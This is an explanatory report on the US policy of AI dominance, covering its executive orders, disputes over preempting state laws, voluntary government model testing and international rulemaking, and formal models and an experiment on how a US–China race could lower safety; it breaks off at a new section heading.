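# AI dominance as national policy: its effects on international AI rules and the US–China race

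## The US AI dominance policy and where international AI rules are made

Since January 2025 the United States government has made global leadership the main aim of its artificial intelligence (AI) policy and has treated most rules on AI risk as obstacles to that aim. President Donald Trump and his officials call the goal "dominance" and describe AI development as a race between countries, with China as the main rival. The policy rests almost entirely on executive orders, a published plan and a security memorandum. Congress has enacted little of it, so a later president could undo it about as fast as Trump undid Joe Biden's.

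The policy affects other countries because most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are American. Over the same years, other governments have been writing treaties, standards and laws on AI. A government that gives up its own rules might lose influence over that work, but the administration expects the world's dependence on American chips and models to give it all the influence it needs.

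### From reporting duties to a race

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Most of this order assigned tasks to agencies, such as appointing chief AI officers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidance on generative AI. A narrow part of the order bound companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. The order did not require developers to get a licence or give the government new power to stop a model's release.

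Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. This ended the order's reporting duty for developers, and no federal duty has replaced it. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The plan's purpose, as quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House budget office also rewrote its guidance on the government's own use of AI, but still requires agencies to test and monitor their high-impact uses.

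The plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July 2025 with more than 90 proposed actions. CNAS, a Washington security think tank, reprinted its opening with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). The foreign side of the policy depends on a claim in that opening: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan adds that economic and military benefits will follow, and the next sentence refers to the American victory in the space race. The government's web page, *AI Action Plan*, repeats the claim about standards almost word for word.

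The size of the US AI industry would translate into influence over standards mainly through exports. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, proposes selling packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan argues that if the United States failed to meet this demand, those countries would turn to its rivals. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for chips and minerals, later formalized part of that alliance.

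The word "standard" has two meanings in this argument, and the argument is much stronger for the first. The plan says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become "global standards in some areas of business". Here a standard is the product most people use, and a large ecosystem plainly helps a country supply it. The second kind of standard is a rule, such as how a developer must test a model or how soon it must report an accident. The plan does little to connect the first kind to the second. A country can run its ministries on American models and still fine the American developer under its own law.

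America's AI Action Plan covers international rules in a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", which names the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. According to the plan, too many of these bodies' efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The State and Commerce Departments are to use the American position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The section does not recommend leaving any of them, though American officials took a harder line in later speeches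 at the United Nations. For export controls, the plan favours agreements among smaller groups of countries, so as not to rely solely on treaty bodies.

At home, the plan directs agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden. It directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk. But it also calls for government testing of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and for a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. A proposed new rule would require research institutions with federal funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders and customers. This requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. The administration, then, objects to rules that might slow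 developers, but has been willing to regulate elsewhere.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

With the federal reporting duty gone, the states became the main American source of binding rules on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework stating which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a risk threshold. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes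 Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The administration wants preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state laws, but has found it hard to get. Supporters first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1. The legal scholar Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the decision as a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose such a freeze. The law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* treats the vote as the best evidence that sweeping preemption will struggle in Congress. In December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, gave up an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption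 defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both failures to the sponsors' attempt to remove state rules without putting a meaningful federal standard in their place.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He had declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Under the order, the Justice Department formed a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" ones. The order also raised the possibility of withholding federal money. It cannot itself repeal state laws, which stay in effect until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

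The best-known court case concerns discrimination by algorithms, which has little to do with frontier risk. In April 2026 the developer xAI sued to block a Colorado law on the subject, and the Justice Department asked to join. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state law Trump's order had singled out. The court let the department join, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), and the government's complaint relies on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be hard to use against a duty to publish a safety framework or report an accident.

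Direct pressure and the risk of losing federal funding seem to have achieved more than litigation. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state stood to lose $900 million in federal broadband funding. Republicans control both states' legislatures. Illinois, where Democrats govern, still enacted its law about seven months after Trump's order.

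Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have come to include federal requirements for AI developers. The White House's recommendations of March 2026, as described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, would override state laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving the states some authority. In June a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a draft Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and set federal requirements for frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could still override three state laws on frontier developers. After seven weeks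 of revisions, the sponsors released the FRONTIER Act. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, it provides for narrower preemption, published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports to a new under secretary of commerce.

By September, the federal rules proposed in exchange for overriding state AI laws had expanded again. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted their draft bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The power to block models would go well beyond anything in Biden's order.

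By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers. The 2025 moratorium offered nothing in exchange for preempting state laws, but every serious draft since June 2026 has included federal duties.

### What remains at the federal level

Government testing of AI models before release continued under the Trump administration as a voluntary practice. Biden's Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

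The three companies in that title signed on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. This gives CAISI substantial access, but companies can decline to provide it. CAISI also has no basis in statute, which is why the draft Great American AI Act included text to establish it in law.

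Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate channel. He had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier because of his own concerns about the policy, as O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

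- Agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models and fix a threshold.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it and so count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, which the two sides choose together.

Under another clause, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order does not mention CAISI, although Commerce has a consulting role through NIST. It also limits the tests to cyber capabilities, whereas the 2025 plan also called for evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of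 attack.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it, so other governments cannot copy it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), American allies were among those waiting to see it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework, which covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and apparently left out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Critics from opposite camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only the companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

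Three days after Order 14409, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) for the military and the intelligence agencies. It replaces Biden's memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, and sets out four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, so a developer that insists on being able to disable its system in military use risks losing its contracts. Waivers can last no more than a year.

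Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it keeps commanders answerable for their use. How much protection remains depends on guidance, some of it classified, that agencies had yet to write. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, interprets the June documents as a turn from deregulating industry towards building AI into national security. If that interpretation is common in China, US officials will have to overcome it when they offer assurances about caution.

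### Who makes international AI rules

International rulemaking includes treaties and every other means by which governments and companies come to share expectations, or norms, about how to build and use AI across borders. Five kinds of rule matter, and a different set of people decides each.

| Kind of rule | Who decides | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments negotiate, then each ratifies at home | States that ratify | Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 |
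| Declaration | Leaders or ministers | Nobody in law | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 |
| Technical standard | National standards bodies and experts, many from companies | Whoever adopts it, or must follow it under a law or contract | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems, 2023 |
| Market rule | The legislature or regulator of one large market | Any company that does business there | EU AI Act, 2024 |
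| Company commitment | The company's own management | The company, for as long as it keeps its word | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 |

The dominance policy affects each kind differently. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so US ratification was unlikely under Biden too. A president can join a declaration quickly, without Congress, and the next president can ignore it just as easily.

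Technical standards depend less on who is in the White House. The American member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private institute, and engineers from American companies sit on ISO's committees under either party. The plan's claim about large ecosystems is most plausible in those committees, because the companies with the most products tend to have the most experts to send.

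Market rules, by contrast, can spread abroad only from a country that has adopted them. The best-known mechanism is the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside Europe because they find it cheaper to meet one strict standard everywhere. California's law could in principle spread the same way, but federal preemption would end that possibility unless Congress replaced it with a comparable rule. Washington does have one powerful way to reach foreign companies through export controls on advanced chips, but these restrict who may buy American technology and don't set standards for how developers test their models.

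Company commitments are voluntary, and a developer can weaken them whenever it thinks a competitor is gaining. In 2026, some developers publicly asked for a slower pace.

A government needs rules at home to shape market rules abroad, almost by definition, but it probably does not need them to shape technical standards. Whether it needs them to shape treaties and declarations is contested. The dominance policy is reducing American influence if partners reject American proposals, or adopt someone else's text, because no American law backs those proposals. If partners accept the proposals because they need American chips and models, the policy is working as the administration hoped.

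It is hard to tell whether describing AI as a race between states makes developers less careful, because developers also compete commercially. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be rivals for customers even if US officials had never mentioned China, so a developer that drops a promise may be responding to a domestic competitor. A case counts against the race framing only if it shows that a government or company gave up a precaution because of the foreign rival, and that commercial pressure alone would not have led it to do so.

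## Why a race can lower safety, and whether the United States and China are in one

Competing developers can all prefer safe AI and still take risks that none would take without rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of how this happens. The model leaves out most of what real AI companies do, but its results depend on how far ahead the leader is and how badly its rivals would fare if it won, and the US dominance policy might change both.

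### The racing model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five parts:

- Capability (c) measures how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions.
- Safety (s) is the level of precaution the team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
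- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity (e) measures how bad it is for a team if a rival succeeds. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At 0.4, an example from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

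Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader picks a safety level s, and the follower has two options. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so it expects (1 − e)s. If it wants to win, it has to make up the whole gap in capability by being less careful than the leader, which means cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its own AI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays when

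s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Lower safety would make its AI less likely to work, so the leader chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is the paper's formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing and at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from overtaking, so it has no reason to try. If enmity rises to 1, losing is worth nothing to the follower, so it will overtake for any chance of success. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, although neither team's capability has changed.

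| Leader's lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Until safety reaches its maximum, it depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity. A government that doubles its developers' lead makes them safer unless enmity at least doubles too. The dominance policy may be increasing both, since chip controls aim to widen the American lead and talk of dominance could raise enmity.

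### How talk of dominance could act like enmity

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as typical of the American debate. If the winner takes everything, a rival's success leaves the loser with almost nothing, which is what enmity close to 1 means. The paper also quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan means that a rival's victory is worse than disaster. That is enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model.

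The paper gives every team the same level of enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's, because only the follower is deciding whether to overtake. So as long as American developers lead, their safety in the model depends on how much their Chinese rivals fear an American victory. An American promise to dominate the world gives those rivals a reason to fear it. If Chinese developers led, their safety would depend in the same way on American hostility towards China.

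Domestic competitors limit how much calmer relations with China can improve safety. When the leader has several rivals at different distances, each sets a ceiling on the leader's safety, and the lowest ceiling applies. Suppose an American company trails the leader by 0.1 and has enmity of 0.2, while a Chinese company trails by 0.3 and has enmity of 1. The American rival sets a ceiling of 0.5 and the Chinese rival a ceiling of 0.3, so the Chinese ceiling applies even though that company is further behind. If the Chinese company's enmity fell to 0.5, its ceiling would rise to 0.6, and the American rival's ceiling of 0.5 would apply instead. Reducing the Chinese company's enmity further would not raise the leader's safety.

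Nobody has measured enmity between real developers, and political speeches may reflect hostility that already existed. Enmity can also exist without hostility, because a company that stands to lose its whole market behaves much like one that hates its competitor. Bova and colleagues analyse a "windfall clause", under which companies promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives away half the prize to causes that its rivals value as highly as winning themselves, effective enmity halves. With a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1, this doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

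### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety would win it the race, whereas an uninformed team can expect the same cut to improve its chances only slightly.

How much teams know about capabilities can greatly change the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas put the risk at zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. However, sharing information can be safer than keeping it private when enmity is low and a little extra risk adds a lot of speed. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the three figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so ignorance is still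 safest.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, show how much this depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. They add luck, so that a small advantage improves a team's odds without guaranteeing a win. With public information, teams that discover they are close still cut corners on safety, as before, but teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads are highly decisive, the second effect is stronger, and public information is usually safer than private information. Two governments that share test results could therefore make a close, winner-takes-all race more dangerous and a looser one less dangerous.

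The same paper drops the assumption that only the winner can cause harm. Risk rises as the outcome depends more on the losers' precautions, because the teams furthest behind take the fewest precautions and every team is tempted to rely on the others' care. This seems more realistic, since a company in third place can still release a dangerous model.

### What people did in an experimental race

The models assume that people respond to these incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into a simple race to see how they behaved. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

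Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in each round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

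Only players who won or tied risked losing their earnings from the race. A player who won or tied after playing Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing them all, depending on the version of the game. Playing Unsafe less often reduced that chance in proportion. In a nine-round game, a single Unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe, and it carried a risk of only 10% even in the 90% version.

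Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and neither did players' appetite for risk, as measured by a separate gambling task.

The opponent's last move predicted behaviour better. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. This link was weaker in the regression planned beforehand, which allows for differences between pairs, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

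The finding in the paper's title is shakier. It comes from exploratory analyses done after the planned tests had failed. In the most detailed of these, when both players had just played Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

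The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads by imitation, but little to the idea that falling behind causes it. Because every participant had a rival, the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one.

### Two other models of the race

An evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a more mixed picture of how competition affects safety than the racing model, which makes competition look uniformly bad. In a simulated population, players meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their opponent. Unsafe players work v times as fast as safe ones but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings, with probability p for those who never take precautions.

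When the prize is large and close, two risk thresholds matter. Two unsafe players finish v times as fast as two safe ones but lose their earnings with probability p. Everyone does better playing safe if p is above 1 − 1/v, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). The second threshold is higher because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If skipping precautions makes work 50% faster, everyone does better playing safe when the risk is above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only when it is above 78%.

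When the risk from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, players develop unsafely even though they would all gain from safety, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they behave safely without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe development brings higher average earnings, which regulation would reduce. When the prize is far off, safe strategies do well if the danger or the chance of getting caught is high enough, but under some conditions welfare would rise if players took more risks.

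This is probably the best theoretical defence of the dominance policy. If the danger is small and the gain in speed is large, rules do more harm than good. But the defence depends heavily on who suffers, because the model measures welfare only as the players' own average payoff. A one-in-three chance of disaster would be much harder to justify if the disaster also harmed people who had no share in the prize.

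Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons companies might go too fast. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each company also bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe at one would destroy the value of all of them. In the paper's model, companies choose how much computing power to put into making AI more capable, while their safety effort stays fixed at 5% of the total.

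Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. In the model, three racing companies devote half of their computing power to capability research and get from the first to the second in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximizes their joint value, they devote 0.06% of their computing power to it, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

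The share of that gap that comes from the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in risk disappears. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

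These figures describe a scenario, not real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chose a contest strength that produces that result. The calculation therefore cannot test whether competition for a prize explains how fast real companies move.

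The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would bring. Extra safety work loses some of its effect because the companies race faster. When every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk falls only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race.

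All three companies in this model are domestic, and China does not appear in it. Under these assumptions, commercial rivalry alone is enough to produce a severe race.

### Does safety cost speed?

In both the racing model and the evolutionary one, precautions slow a developer down by definition. Rendall and colleagues make the same assumption about the real world, writing that developers can build general AI faster and more easily if they disregard its safety. The law professor Gilad Abiri disagrees about regulation, arguing in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that companies report faster development under well-designed governance. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental rules, so it may not apply to AI.

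Some safety research has clearly helped developers compete, and a company would do this kind of work in any race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers train the model, grew partly out of work on making AI follow human intentions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) credits this technique with making chatbots like ChatGPT possible.

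Other precautions delay release, as when a developer holds back a finished AI model for three months of testing. The racing model applies to these precautions much more than to disclosure. Biden's reporting requirement never made developers wait for permission, so ending it can't have sped them up much.

### Is there one prize?

In all the models above, the winner gets a prize that the others don't. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, challenged this idea in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). He wrote that Washington treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", as it once treated the space race and the nuclear build-up. He argued that this premise is misleading because the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership.

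*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, describes at least five separate races. They include inventing the best systems, putting AI to use in national security, spreading it through the economy and shaping the technology that other countries adopt. A country could lead in one and trail in another. Only some of these races reward a developer for skipping precautions on a new model. Spreading AI through the economy, for instance, requires getting hospitals and factories to use it well, which is slow work that an accident could set back.

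The argument that the race will have a single winner rests on AI that does AI research. Amadori and colleagues call this argument the "dominance doctrine" and break it into steps. At some point AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up. Whoever reaches that point first pulls further ahead, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader then uses this advantage to build weapons and defences that can disarm every rival, including nuclear powers. On this view, a few months could decide who wins.

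Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* replies that no single threshold makes a country all-powerful and that competitors copy what leaders build. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted four years. By the Asia Society's account, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to about two or three months while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Abiri makes a similar point with older figures, in which the performance gap fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

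The sceptics are right that the shrinking gap of the past few years counts against a durable lead. But it does not refute the dominance doctrine, whose supporters expect gaps to widen only once AI does most of the research. Rendall and colleagues think the role of coding agents at AI companies may already be a first sign of that stage.

The belief that the race has a single prize would be dangerous even if it were false. In the racing model, developers choose how safe to be based on what they expect to lose, so a company or government that wrongly thinks second place means ruin will cut safety as much as if it were right.

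### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the race is partly a fiction. The disputed story is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and plans to turn it into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh still takes the underlying danger seriously and, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, accepts as plausible that a leader could one day keep its advantage indefinitely.

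The race framing took hold in Washington before Trump returned to office. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that three ideas spread there after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: that AI matching human abilities was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first to reach it would dominate. Policy under Biden then focused on slowing China down by restricting its access to chips. Much of the picture of China behind the dominance policy therefore came from the Biden years. If the race framing has increased hostility, some of that increase came before January 2025.

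Rendall and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence as of October 2026, do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. They also find that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, as it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, arguing that the contest is not a race and is not worth running.

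People who believe China is racing can cite its own leaders. In 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology whose chips and software China must master. Abiri, who quotes both speeches, also cites Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, who described AI in the Communist Party's newspaper as the "strategic commanding height" of competition between major powers. Chinese companies have similar ambitions. The head of Alibaba has called artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks, the company's primary objective.

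China has also relaxed rules to help its companies. The government dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 measures on generative AI, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage.

The strongest form of this reply holds even without proof of what Beijing intends. China's internal debates are hidden, so the lack of public talk about superintelligence is weak evidence that nobody is planning for it. If a small lead could become permanent, an American government that waited for proof would find out too late. A country two or three months behind can also change its plans quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard for this reason. He said a healthy lead would give the country time to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and then let it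 negotiate rules with China from a position of strength.

In the racing model, a bigger lead allows more safety but does not guarantee it, so the model supports only part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. They point out that the current administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would share human aims. They also ask why China would stand by while the United States built a decisive weapon, when states that feared a rival's sudden rise have often attacked first.

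The Chinese quotations show that China wants to lead in AI and to stop depending on foreign technology, which few people dispute, but they do not show that it is racing for one decisive prize. In the speech to the Politburo, Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The 2023 measures still require companies to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. China has therefore competed while keeping binding duties on developers of a kind that the US federal government does not impose.

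On present evidence, the two countries are competing hard over AI, but only American leaders openly describe the competition as one that a single country will win. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the American account of a race takes hold, China may feel compelled to join the race.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems, and argues that the political effect of the race story is what Abiri calls a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its adversary and can deal with the risks after it has won. This makes sense only if the speed gained produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers substantially, and the lead adds more to national security than the missing rules would have. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

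Companies have used the argument openly. When the White House asked for advice on its AI plan in March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and said that state AI laws could weaken US competitiveness and national security. Google said that policy would decide the outcome of a global competition, and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and urged the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly.

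The argument that regulating American companies helps China is older than the current policy. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites, included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That claim concerned monopoly in social networks rather than AI.

This record shows that the race framing is convenient for companies that want fewer rules, but they may still be sincere, and the argument may still be correct. It also does not always persuade lawmakers. Supporters of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but almost every senator voted against it.

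A government can believe it is in a race without deregulating AI. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. His national security adviser, Sullivan (2026), still calls technology the central front of the US–China rivalry in *The Tech High Ground*. Their administration tried to hold China back, but it also required American developers to report their safety tests.

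## Cold War accidents in nuclear plants and crewed spaceflight

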